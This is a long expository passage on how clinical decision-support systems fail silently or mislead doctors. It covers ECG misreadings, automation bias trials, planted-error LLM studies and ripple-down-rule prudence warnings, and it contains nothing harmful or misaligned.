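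The rules came from patient records rather than interviews with specialists. The researchers used software to find patterns in the records of 555 patients and about 3,000 visits at a clinic at Emory University, and turned these patterns into if-then rules. One rule recommends that men whose tinnitus was caused by noise change from one model of sound device to another. It has a "confidence" of 80 percent, meaning that its conclusion was true in 80 percent of the past cases that matched its conditions.

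The researchers tested the system on five patients, one from each of the five categories that the therapy uses. It assigned each patient a category, the same one the physician chose in four cases, but recommended a treatment for only three of the five. For the other two, a 49-year-old man whose problem followed ear surgery and a 77-year-old woman with hearing loss, no treatment rule matched. The researchers attribute this to the limited number of rules they had entered before the test.

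In practice this could become a silent failure, if a doctor took the missing recommendation to mean that no change in treatment was necessary.

The misclassified patient was a 36-year-old man whose tinnitus followed a car accident. The physician had placed him in the category for patients with a minimal problem, but the system placed him in the category for significant tinnitus. Its explanation was that the tinnitus often made him irritable and anxious. The physician had noted contradictory information in the interview and inconsistent hearing tests, but the system still produced a definite category.

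The confidence for this patient was 60.3 percent, the lowest of the five, but a correct answer for another patient had a confidence of only 66.7 percent. A threshold between the two would have separated them in this test, though five patients are far too few to show that it would work in general. The confidence figure measures how well a rule held for earlier patients, so it cannot show whether a new patient's record contradicts itself.

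The mistake may not have mattered much here, because the physician had treated the man according to the category the system chose. Tarnowska and colleagues describe the system as 80 percent accurate in preliminary testing, but that figure comes from four patients out of five, so the test illustrates the two kinds of failure better than it estimates how common they are.

### Why missing alerts are hard to count

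Silent failures in hospital alert systems are harder to measure than wrong diagnoses because a log has no entry for an alert that should have appeared but did not. To count these failures, someone has to identify the patients who needed an alert by a method that doesn't rely on the rule that produces it.

Suppose a hospital has an alert that reminds doctors to order a thyroid test for patients who take amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid, and have not had the test for a year. A separate search of the records finds 200 patients on the drug who were overdue for the test, but the log shows alerts for only 150 of them. The rule failed silently in 25 percent of the cases it was meant for, and a reviewer who checked only the log would see 150 correct alerts and no errors.

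Such a rule can also stop working after years of good results, without anyone editing it. It might recognise the drug by an internal code. If the pharmacy changes the code and nobody updates the rule, the rule no longer matches new prescriptions. Patients whose records still contain the old code continue to trigger the alert, so alerts decline gradually. No error message appears, and doctors are unlikely to notice because many of their patients rightly trigger no alert.

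A hospital can look for this failure by tracking how often each alert appears and investigating sudden or steady declines. It can also test the system after every update with a few fictitious patients who should trigger the alert. Tracking will not expose a rule that has missed the same patients since its first day, because there is no earlier, higher figure for comparison. Fictitious patients can expose such a rule, but only if they include the kind of patient it misses.

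## Why might a doctor not notice the error at once?

No set of test patients will expose every error, so doctors must catch the rest. McCarthy was not very worried about this, and presumed that a physician would know what MYCIN's advice on cholera left out.

He was probably right about cholera, since replacing lost fluid is basic medical knowledge. Relying on the doctor is less safe when the mistake concerns something he knows little about, or when the screen shows nothing for him to question.

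### Three errors on a doctor's desk

A doctor would reject a report that a man is pregnant, but only if the report mentioned the pregnancy. The thyroid rules from the 1989 listing set the fact "pregnant" whenever the request note contains the letters "preg". Suppose a doctor writes "tired, wife pregnant" about a male patient. Unless another rule checks the patient's sex, the engine treats him as pregnant. Pregnancy changes thyroid hormone levels, so a later rule might attribute an abnormal result to pregnancy, and the printed comment might say only that the thyroid results are acceptable. The doctor would then see a plausible wrong answer without seeing the impossible conclusion that led to it.

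Programs that read electrocardiograms sometimes give wrong answers that look plausible. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart quiver irregularly. In atrial flutter, they beat very fast but regularly. Both can lead to a stroke, so doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause bleeding. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) includes a tracing from a patient who moved their left leg during the recording. The program mistook the resulting waves for atrial flutter. The waves are missing from lead I, which records only the voltage between the two arms, and this is a clue that they came from the leg. A doctor who doesn't think of this may miss the error, because the diagnosis is common and the tracing seems to fit it.

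In the third example, the program fails to report a heart attack. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* describes a test on 200 electrocardiograms recorded before patients reached the hospital. Half showed an ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a type of heart attack that usually calls for an emergency procedure to reopen an artery. The program raised no false alarms, but it recognised only 58 of the 100 heart attacks. If an ambulance crew alerted the hospital only when the program reported a heart attack, the other 42 patients would have arrived without a team waiting.

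The program's most common messages in the missed cases were "data quality prohibits interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed". The first is an abstention, and both give a careful reader a reason to look again. But a crew that only checks for the words "heart attack" would treat either message like a normal result.

### How many wrong readings do doctors correct?

Most errors by electrocardiograph programs involve conditions the programs cover, so they are not out-of-scope cases. They are still useful evidence because a doctor reading a printed diagnosis usually can't tell whether the program misread the tracing or had no suitable diagnosis to offer.

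Lindow and colleagues collected every electrocardiogram in which the program had reported atrial fibrillation or flutter at 31 Swedish primary care centres over about six months. They kept the first one for each patient, 988 in all, and experts reread them. They then checked the patients' records to see what the doctor had done about each wrong reading.

Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, had done much the same with hospital patients.

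| | Bogun and colleagues, hospital | Lindow and colleagues, primary care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a computer diagnosis of the rhythm disorder | 1,085 | 988 |
| Patients with a wrong computer diagnosis | 382 (35%) | 89 (9%) |
| Wrong diagnoses that the doctor did not correct | 92 of 382 (24%) | 36 of 77 with a recorded reading (47%) |
| Patients who received inappropriate treatment | 39, including heart rhythm drugs and anticoagulants | 12 on anticoagulants, plus 2 on other heart drugs |

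The gap between 35 and 9 percent is partly due to Bogun and colleagues including several electrocardiograms per patient, since a patient with many tracings has more chances of a wrong reading. Of the individual tracings, 19 percent were wrong. The two studies also covered different programs, more than a decade apart.

Doctors reject computer advice quite often. The hospital doctors corrected about three quarters of the wrong diagnoses, and the Swedish primary care doctors about half. In the hospital study, the wrong diagnoses that doctors did not correct led to unnecessary treatment for 39 patients and unnecessary tests for 90.

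Neither study could count the patients whose disorder the program had missed, because both started from tracings on which it had reported the disorder. The Swedish centres recorded electrocardiograms for about 12,000 other patients in the same months, but the researchers did not reread these.

Hospitals could make this blind spot worse by having doctors read only the tracings that the ECG device has classified as abnormal. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* mentions this proposal, which is meant to save doctors time, and warns that it increases the risk of error. The same article reports 28 tracings on which the device failed to recognise a conduction disturbance, a fault in how the electrical signal spreads through the heart. Under the proposal, a doctor would never see such a tracing if the device had classified it as normal.

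### Do doctors make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided?

A doctor who accepts a computer's wrong reading might have made the same mistake without it. To find out whether the computer's readings cause mistakes, researchers have to compare doctors who see them with doctors who do not.

Lindow and colleagues describe a 2003 trial in which Tsai and colleagues had internal medicine residents, who are doctors in specialist training, read two equally difficult sets of electrocardiograms. One group saw the computer's interpretation only for the first set, and the other only for the second. Two cardiologists judged whether the computer was right.

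| Computer's interpretation | Residents correct without seeing it | Residents correct after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53% | 68% |
| Wrong | 57% | 48% |

A wrong interpretation lowered the residents' accuracy by 9 percentage points. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. But a correct interpretation raised their accuracy by 15 points, so the program would have lowered their overall accuracy only if it had been wrong on more than five out of eight tracings.

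Suppose it is right in 900 tracings out of 1,000. By Tsai's figures, the residents would then get 135 more of those 900 right, and 9 fewer of the other 100. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would see a large improvement and would not notice the nine new mistakes. (This assumes that the residents' reactions stay the same when the program's error rate changes, which they may not.)

Lindow and colleagues also summarise an older experiment by Hillson and colleagues with simulated cases. Computer interpretations made primary care physicians more accurate and cut their reading time by 25 percent. In two of the cases the computer misidentified the rhythm, and only 24 percent of the physicians corrected one error and 10 percent the other. The saved time is a benefit, though some of it presumably comes from physicians looking less closely at the tracing.

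A wrong reading can also influence a doctor who does not accept it. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, a randomised trial, residents received the same electrocardiogram with or without an erroneous computer interpretation. The interpretation did not affect how they read the tracing, but 30 percent of those who saw it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10 percent of the others. The difference remained among residents who read the tracing as showing a poor blood supply, at 54 percent compared with 25 percent.

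The trial used a single tracing, so the effect may be larger or smaller than usual. But if the effect is general, studies that measure only whether doctors corrected the reading will underestimate the harm. Some of the 41 Swedish patients whose doctors corrected the diagnosis may still have had a test or referral because of the error.

### Why a wrong answer does not stand out

In the Swedish study, the program was wrong in 7 percent of the tracings it labelled as atrial fibrillation and 34 percent of those it labelled as atrial flutter. A doctor who knew only the overall error rate of 9 percent would trust a reading of flutter far too much. The doctor would need a separate error rate for each diagnosis, and ideally for each kind of patient, but a printed diagnosis does not normally include these rates.

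Errors are also too rare for a doctor to learn these rates from experience. The 89 wrong readings came from 31 centres, an average of about three per centre in six months. Several doctors may share a centre, so one of them could easily go half a year without seeing a wrong reading, and might not recognise one if they did see it.

If nine out of ten readings are right and the waiting room is full, a doctor will probably check less, which is quite reasonable. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are near the end of a shift. It also reports that doctors are most inclined to stop looking for further evidence when the system's output indicates that a case is normal. If so, a false all-clear is harder to catch than a false diagnosis.

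The patient's reason for the visit often doesn't help the doctor spot the error either. Nearly half of the Swedish patients with a wrong reading had come for a routine visit for a condition such as high blood pressure or diabetes, and only 3 percent had come because of palpitations. Atrial fibrillation does not always cause symptoms, so feeling well does not rule it out.

### What an explanation can and cannot reveal

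MYCIN could explain its reasoning so that the physician could decide whether to accept it, and McCarthy counted this among the program's major innovations. But an explanation exposes some kinds of mistakes and not others.

A program might report atrial fibrillation if the rhythm is irregular and there are no P waves, the small waves that normally precede each heartbeat. Lindow and colleagues think programs probably use criteria like these, although they know of no publication that describes the method in detail. They show one tracing whose rhythm is irregular because of extra beats, but which has small P waves that are easiest to see in one of the chest leads. If the program reported that it had found no P waves, the explanation would help a doctor because that condition was false, and the doctor could find the P waves on the tracing.

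The moving leg is a harder case. The explanation might be that the tracing shows regular flutter waves at a certain rate, and when the doctor looks at the tracing, he sees them. The program has no exception for waves caused by movement, so the doctor has to supply it himself.

A doctor who checks every condition listed in an explanation may therefore become more confident in a wrong answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of artificial intelligence in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in incorrect recommendations. It also reports that users defer more to a system when its output is harder to check independently. Most of this research concerns systems that learn from data. Their explanations may show how they reached an answer less accurately than a list of fired rules does,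 so MYCIN's explanations might have done somewhat better.

When a program fails silently, it may have nothing to explain. A doctor could ask MYCIN why it had not reached a particular conclusion, but only if he already had that conclusion in mind. A doctor who suspects a parathyroid problem will follow up the raised calcium anyway, but one who needs the program's help won't know to ask about it.

### Advice where the doctor knows least

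Doctors have the most reason to consult a system about cases they find difficult, which are also the cases where they are least able to judge its advice. In the Swedish study, the primary care doctor asked a cardiologist for an opinion in nine cases, and all nine patients got the correct diagnosis. The doctors who asked must already have had some doubt, which would have helped them catch the error, while the others apparently saw no reason to ask.

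*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the effect of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new artificial intelligence product, but the researchers had written them. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

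| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that tested them only with correct suggestions would not have discovered how much they differed. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the cases wrong.

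The experiment does not show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion, so part of each drop may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. In a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice reduced accuracy below the baseline. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often.

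Doctors also cannot rely on feeling uncertain when they are wrong. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), readers of electrocardiograms rated their confidence in each interpretation, and these ratings had little to do with accuracy. Doctors who ask a colleague only when in doubt will therefore miss many errors. In the same study, computer proposals made readers more accurate overall, but a single wrong proposal made them substantially less accurate.

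### Evidence that arrives late or never

Doctors usually discover a false alarm about a heart attack quickly, because specialists examine the arteries soon afterwards. Many other errors go unnoticed for much longer. MYCIN's users often had to choose an antibiotic a day or two before the laboratory could identify the organism. Even then, the patient's progress might not show whether the drug was the right one, because patients may recover without its help or get worse because they are very ill.

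The feedback is even worse with anticoagulants. They lower the risk of stroke, so a successfully treated patient is expected not to have one, but a patient who never had atrial fibrillation usually won't have one either. The doctor therefore sees no reason to doubt the diagnosis unless the patient starts to bleed, and bleeding is also a known risk for patients who do need the drug.

Of the 12 Swedish patients who wrongly received anticoagulants, five later got a correct diagnosis, at a follow-up visit or from the regional service that supervises such treatment. None of the 12 had a major bleed in the period the records covered. Lindow and colleagues warn that a diagnosis tends to "stick" to a patient and can affect later treatment. They suggest that doctors at the anticoagulation service who are skilled in electrocardiography should reread the tracings. A specialist would then check the diagnosis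 before the long wait for an outcome.

Some diagnoses can persist even after a test seems to refute them. In the study by Bogun and colleagues, 43 patients received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal (intermittent) atrial fibrillation because of a wrong reading. If such a patient's next electrocardiogram is normal, the doctor can conclude that the heart happened to be in its normal rhythm that day.

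### When doctors stop paying attention

A doctor can miss an error by trusting a system too much. Alert fatigue can also cause a doctor to miss one, because a doctor who sees many needless alerts may learn to dismiss them all.

Suppose a prescribing system shows a doctor 40 alerts a day, and two of them matter. If he closes them all unread, he is right 38 times out of 40. Reading each one properly would take 30 seconds, or 20 minutes a day in total, and he would mostly learn that the alert did not apply to his patient. The two important alerts look like the others, so he closes them too.

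Electrocardiograph programs seem to provoke a similar reaction. Most clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* said they did not trust the automatic interpretation. One called it "wildly inaccurate", and another said that ignoring it was probably the first thing students learn about reading an electrocardiogram. A third recalled a printed warning of a heart attack when he or she could see no evidence of one in the tracing. Such warnings can cause stress even when the clinician thinks they are wrong.

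What clinicians say in interviews may differ from what they do in a busy clinic. The Swedish doctors accepted 47 percent of the wrong readings, but they were not the clinicians interviewed and may have been trained differently. A doctor may also dismiss alerts and still depend on the system. If he closes every warning but assumes that a prescription without one is safe, he would experience the unannounced loss of the amiodarone alert only as one fewer interruption.

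Hospitals can reduce alert fatigue by switching off alerts that rarely matter, and this is probably worthwhile. But each alert they switch off leaves the screen blank for some patients, and if the remaining alerts are mostly useful, doctors may trust a blank screen more than before.

### Right answers gained and lost

In *Automation bias*, a systematic review of research from several fields, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note that most studies find people perform better overall with decision support. But they complain that researchers often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce. A study can expose such errors only if it reports answers that changed from right to wrong separately from those that changed from wrong to right.

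*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) did report both. The 216 participants were 72 faculty physicians, 72 residents and 72 final-year medical students from three American medical centres. Each worked on nine difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, they wrote a ranked list of possible diagnoses without help, then consulted either Iliad or QMR and wrote a new list. Iliad contained 920 diseases and QMR 623.

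After the loss of one participant's data, there were 1,935 consultations:

- The correct diagnosis was on the first list in 764 cases (39.5 percent).
- In 232 cases (12.0 percent), it was missing from the first list but appeared on the second.
- In 117 cases (6.0 percent), it was on the first list but missing from the second.
- It was on the second list in 879 cases (45.4 percent).

Participants lost about one correct diagnosis for every two they gained. Of those who had the right diagnosis at first, 15 percent dropped it after using the program. The net gain of 5.9 percentage points does not show these losses.

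Users were also fairly independent of the program. In 82 percent of the consultations, it made no difference to whether the correct diagnosis was on the list. Students gained more than residents and faculty, perhaps because they had more to learn from the program's suggestions. QMR helped more than Iliad, although it contained fewer diseases.

The programs cannot be blamed for all 117 losses. Every participant used a program the second time, so no group reconsidered the cases without one. Some people would have changed their answers anyway, from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Whether the gain is worth the losses also depends on the diseases. Two more correct diagnoses of a harmless condition would not make up for losing one of a treatable cancer.

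### Doctors with a language model as adviser

The newest trials use language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary sentences. They are still relevant here because the researchers put known errors into the advice and recorded how the doctors responded. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but the studies it reviewed did not test this directly.

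*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using artificial intelligence, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got unmodified recommendations, while the other half got recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

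Three assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent and the other group 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases with errors, the difference in those cases was about 28 points.

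Participants could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70 percent in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Like the mammogram study, the trial had no group without advice, so it does not show whether the flawed recommendations were worse than none.

Physicians who received flawed advice in three of the six cases still put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, or about 4.6 of the six. Even if they got all three cases with sound advice right, they must also have been right in about half of the cases with errors. Some probably rejected the bad advice, and others never looked at it.

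Doctors can reject good advice too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement. Training doctors to be more suspicious of a machine could therefore reduce its benefit, unless they can tell which answers to doubt.

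A second trial with planted errors was an attempt to give them that information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used six cases and 72 physicians, again with prior training. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

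The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). So a warning attached to a particular answer can help even doctors who have already learned that the adviser makes mistakes. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, and the three rating models presumably had no tendency to make those same errors. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, the other models may make it too, and the traffic light could then be green.

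## Can a system be made to say that it has no answer?

The traffic light in that trial came from other language models. Builders of a rule-based system have to base a warning on something else, such as a list of impossible records, the program's own scores, or the patients it has already handled.

### Lists of impossible cases

The simplest safeguard is an input check, which makes the program query an age of 250 or a weight of 6 kilograms for a 20-year-old. Builders can check conclusions the same way. EVA used declarations such as "male and pregnant are incompatible" to check a knowledge base before use, but a program can also compare each patient's conclusions with such a list before printing them. This takes far less work than checking the rules, because the program considers only one patient at a time. If it finds a clash, it can print "these conclusions contradict the record, please check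 both".

That is better than deleting the diagnosis, since the error may be in the declaration. For example, a transgender man whose record says "male" can be pregnant.

Neither check helps with a case that nobody foresaw. The record of the patient with the raised calcium contains nothing impossible, and there are no conclusions to compare. The checks take little work, so there is little reason to leave them out, but a doctor would notice many of the errors they catch even without them.

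### A minimum score

With a reporting threshold, the program names a disease only if its score reaches a set minimum, and otherwise reports that nothing fits well enough. This requires no list of impossible cases. In the invented INTERNIST-1 scores, an unexplained finding cut disease A's score to 20, but A still led by 25 points. A program that checks only the lead would report A, but a minimum score of 30 would prevent that.

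The threshold fails when weak evidence accumulates. Fever, a fast pulse and sweating together brought a blood infection to .784, although they were largely the same finding. If another patient's infection is supported by a single strong rule with a factor of .7, a program with a minimum of .75 reports the badly supported infection and withholds the well supported one. With a minimum of .6 it reports both, and with .8 it reports neither.

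Thresholds are even less useful for percentages that have to add up to 100. In the 2004 workshop proceedings that Kang and colleagues edited, Woo-Chul Cho and Debbie Richards describe an e-mail sorter that asks the user to choose a category if the highest probability is low (they mention 0.2 to 0.3) or if the leading categories are close together. This is sensible for e-mail, but it would not catch the patient who probably had neither disease A nor disease B, because he still got 67 percent for A and 33 percent for B. The higher figure is well above the threshold, and the two are far apart.

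### "None of these" as a hypothesis

A program that calculates probabilities can avoid this if its list of hypotheses includes "none of these". Suppose the builders give A and B a starting probability of 0.45 each and "none of these" the remaining 0.10. A and B fit the findings as well as before, and "none of these" has a fit of 0.05.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Fit | Product | Result |
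|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease A | 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.0009 | 14% |
| Disease B | 0.45 | 0.001 | 0.00045 | 7% |
| None of these | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 79% |

The program can now report that the patient probably has something outside its list. For the other patient, whose fits were 0.2 and 0.1, "none of these" gets only about 4 percent if its fit is again 0.05. Without the extra hypothesis, the two patients had identical percentages.

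A hospital can estimate one of the two new numbers, the starting probability, by counting how many past patients turned out to have a disease that the program lacks. In the Calgary test of QMR, the figure was 17 of 154, or 11 percent. Those patients had all arrived without a diagnosis, so a family doctor would need a different figure. The count also omits patients whose disease nobody ever identified.

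The fit is harder to estimate because "none of these" covers many diseases with different findings. Builders could use the records of patients with unlisted diseases, but there may be few of them, and a new disease need not resemble the old ones. They could also use the frequency of each finding among all patients, but they would then have to multiply the frequencies, which brings back the assumption that fever and a fast pulse are independent. Or they could remove one listed disease at a time and count its patients as having an unknown disease, which would at least give them real patients on whom to test the estimate.

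The result depends heavily on these numbers. If the fit is 0.005 instead of 0.05, the 79 percent falls to 27 percent. Including the hypothesis is still better than leaving it out, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

### A knowledge base that grows by correction

Most of the work on warnings in systems with written rules concerns Compton and Jansen's ripple-down rules. A ripple-down knowledge base starts with a single default rule that always fires. Dazeley (2008) points out in *An Expert System Methodology for SMEs and NPOs* that the system therefore always has a conclusion.

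According to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009), the most frequent conclusion in pathology is "no conclusion", and a builder can use it as the default. In that laboratory setting, it means that the results show nothing abnormal and the doctor need not do anything, not that the system has abstained. With this default, the system would give the same all-clear to a patient whom no other rule covers.

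The knowledge base grows when an expert corrects a wrong conclusion. With the patients from the toy example, it would go like this:

1. A woman with a raised hCG arrives, and only the default rule fires. The pathologist enters "pregnant" as the right conclusion and "hCG raised" as the reason. The program makes this a rule and stores the woman's record with it as the rule's "cornerstone case".
2. A man with a raised hCG arrives, and the program reports that he is pregnant. The pathologist rejects this. The program lists the differences between his record and the woman's, and the pathologist selects "male" and enters "look for a tumour". The program attaches the new rule to the pregnancy rule as an exception, so it tries the new rule only when hCG is raised.
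3. A patient arrives with raised calcium and a normal hCG. The pregnancy rule fails, leaving the default conclusion. The pathologist adds a rule about calcium, which the program tries only when the pregnancy rule has failed.

The last rule that fires supplies the conclusion. The pathologist can build the exception only from features that distinguish the new patient from the stored one, so it cannot change the stored patient's diagnosis. It could still replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one for a patient whose record is not a cornerstone case.

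In this simple version, a man with both raised hCG and raised calcium gets only the comment about a tumour, because the program never reaches the calcium rule. A later version, multiple classification ripple-down rules, follows every branch that applies and can print several conclusions. Richards notes that a conclusion can also be a request for more information or a repeat test. The program is then truly abstaining, but the expert has to write the rule for it. The expert can also add a rule that only stops a wrong conclusion, which may leave the man with a blank report.

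Pathologists built a large system called PEIRS in this way from about 1990, while their laboratory was already using it. They did not need a programmer for each new rule. But the method requires an expert to read every report to find the ones that need correcting. Dazeley objects that this defeats the purpose of having the system.

### Warning about new values

The prudence warnings of Compton and colleagues flag a patient who has a value that is new to the program. They are meant to show the expert which reports to read. The program keeps a separate record of values for each path through the rules, and for numeric values it stores only the lowest and the highest.

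The first man to reach the pregnancy rule after 500 women triggers a warning because of his sex. If the women were all between 17 and 44, a 45-year-old pregnant woman also triggers one, because she is older than any previous patient on this path. If the pathologist accepts her diagnosis, the upper limit rises to 45, and the next 45-year-old woman will not trigger a warning for her age.

If the pathologist rejects a conclusion, the new rule starts with the values of that one patient. At first, almost every patient who reaches the rule will be unusual in some way, so the program gives frequent warnings for rules it has applied to few patients.

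Compton and colleagues first remove identification numbers from the records, since each is new and would trigger a warning. They keep nearly everything else, including data that seems irrelevant to the diagnosis. The pregnancy rule does not test the patient's sex, so a program that tracked only the conditions in its rules would not have flagged the man.

### The thyroid test

For their largest test, Compton and colleagues used 21,822 sets of thyroid results from the Garvan Institute in Sydney, with 60 classifications. They treated the old GARVAN-ES1 program's answers as correct, so if it had misclassified a patient, the new system was marked right only if it made the same mistake.

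Correcting a system through that many cases would have taken a specialist a very long time, so the researchers used a simulated expert. They had a learning program derive a complete set of rules from the cases, then gave the cases one at a time to an empty ripple-down system. Whenever the system's answer was wrong, the simulated expert compared the case with the cornerstone case and chose conditions from the learning program's rules. The researchers repeated this with the cases in four different random orders.

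In one run, the simulated expert corrected every error. In another, it corrected only the errors that came with a warning, which is closer to what would happen if a laboratory relied on the warnings. A needless warning is one attached to a correct answer. The researchers also tried positions from chess and tic-tac-toe.

| Test | Share of errors without a warning | Unwarned errors, share of all cases | Needless warnings, share of all cases |
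|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid, all errors corrected | 8% | 0.2% | 15% |
| Thyroid, only warned errors corrected | 14% | 0.4% | 15% |
| Chess, all errors corrected | 19% | 0.3% | 7% |
| Tic-tac-toe, all errors corrected | 28% | 1.5% | 14% |

When the simulated expert corrected only warned errors, the system was wrong in 2.8 percent of cases. For 10,000 patients, this means:

- About 280 wrong comments, of which 240 carry a warning and 40 do not.
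- About 9,720 correct comments, of which 1,500 carry a needless warning.

The pathologist would therefore get 1,740 warnings, and about one in seven would be right. If he read every report, he would find an error in only one of every 36. About one in 200 of the reports without a warning would be wrong.

This is a good result for such a simple method. The same number of warnings assigned to patients at random would have caught about 17 percent of the errors instead of 86 percent. The system also began with no medical rules, so the figures include the period when it had the fewest rules.

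However, the simulated expert already had an answer for each type of patient, and the growing system only lacked the rule. The test therefore measures how well warnings reveal missing rules and exceptions, not how the system responds to a disease that medicine has not described. A new disease would probably cause a warning if it produced strange laboratory values, but it would not if all the values lay within the familiar ranges.

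### Why near-normal results slipped through

When the simulated expert corrected every error, 47 errors still came without a warning. The researchers examined these by hand and found that nearly all concerned patients whose results were almost normal.

Suppose the rule for normal results has already handled one patient with slightly low thyroxine (the main thyroid hormone) and another with slightly raised TSH. Neither result alone changed the diagnosis. A third patient has both, which together suggest an underactive thyroid. Each value has already occurred in a case handled by this rule, so the program reports the results as normal and gives no warning.

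These are unfortunate errors to miss, because a doctor who reads that everything is normal has little reason to look again. The game results have a similar cause. The significance of an X in the corner of a tic-tac-toe board depends on what is in the other squares, so a method that checks one square at a time misses a lot.

If the program misclassifies a near-normal patient without a warning, nobody adds a rule to correct the error, so the program can misclassify the next such patient too. This accounted for half of the unwarned errors when the simulated expert corrected only errors with warnings. The other half occurred in cases that were difficult in themselves.

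One remedy is to store pairs of values. The program would then detect that slightly low thyroxine and slightly raised TSH had never occurred together on this path. But a thyroid record has 32 items, which form 496 pairs. If each item can be low, normal or high, the program must track 4,464 possible pairs of values for every path, compared with 96 single values. Most patients would probably have a pair not yet stored, at least for a long time. Compton and colleagues thought that pairs would be enough for pathology, since the average PEIRS rule had only one or two conditions, but they expected more needless warnings.

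### Why the warnings do not fit every system

Compton and colleagues used the thyroid data to test a convenient way of adding such warnings to an older expert system, which is to store the values seen with each diagnosis. With this method, the share of errors without a warning rose from 8 to 52 percent.

Several rules can lead to the same diagnosis in different kinds of patients. Suppose one rule diagnoses an underactive thyroid in untreated patients and another does so in patients who take thyroxine. Very high TSH is common among the untreated patients but has never occurred among the treated ones. If the program keeps a single list of past values for both rules, very high TSH in a treated patient will match a value already on the list.

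Storing values for each rule would probably not be enough in a system like MYCIN either. Its rules use conclusions from other rules, so very different patients can reach the same rule by different routes. Editing a rule can also change the route earlier patients would take, and the stored values then describe the wrong group. A ripple-down rules system only adds rules at the ends of existing paths, which largely avoids this problem.

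A hospital could freeze an older knowledge base and store values for its unchanging paths. Compton and colleagues consider this almost a contradiction, because the warnings would reveal errors that nobody was allowed to fix. The arrangement might still be useful where a doctor can correct the report by hand.

### A human expert and fewer missed errors

In an earlier study that Compton and colleagues summarise, a human expert rebuilt 600 rules of a medical expert system by hand. The system warned of every error it made. But it gave needless warnings in about 40 percent of cases, so the expert had far more reports to check than in the simulated study.

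Compton and colleagues attribute the perfect detection to the human expert, who wrote more natural rules than the simulated one. This is plausible, but the data also differed. It came from a larger pathology service, and the records contained many more items unrelated to the thyroid. With more items, there are more chances for something to be new, which increases the needless warnings and may also catch errors that would otherwise be missed. The comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

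The expert said he could dismiss most needless warnings for obvious reasons. For example, TSH rises when the thyroid is underactive, so a TSH higher than any seen before is no reason to doubt that diagnosis. Compton and colleagues proposed a second set of rules to withdraw such warnings but had not tested it. Richards describes a similar need for filters, such as one to stop the program from checking a man's phase of ovulation.

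A filter also carries some risk, because it is another rule written with typical patients in mind. If it hides every warning about high TSH, it will also hide one caused by a laboratory error.

Compton and colleagues also proposed printing "credentials" with each conclusion, showing how many patients the rule has handled and how often an expert has had to correct it. They collected this information and believed it would help users judge how reliable a conclusion is, but did not test whether it changed what users did.

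### Watching which rules fire

Dazeley and Kang tried a different approach, Rated MCRDR. It adds a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to multiple classification ripple-down rules. Each rule that contributes to a conclusion switches on one input to the network. Over time, the network learns which combinations of rules usually go with conclusions that the expert accepts. Their later paper, *Detecting the knowledge boundary with prudence analysis* (2008), describes this as analysing the structure of the knowledge instead of comparing a case with archived ones.

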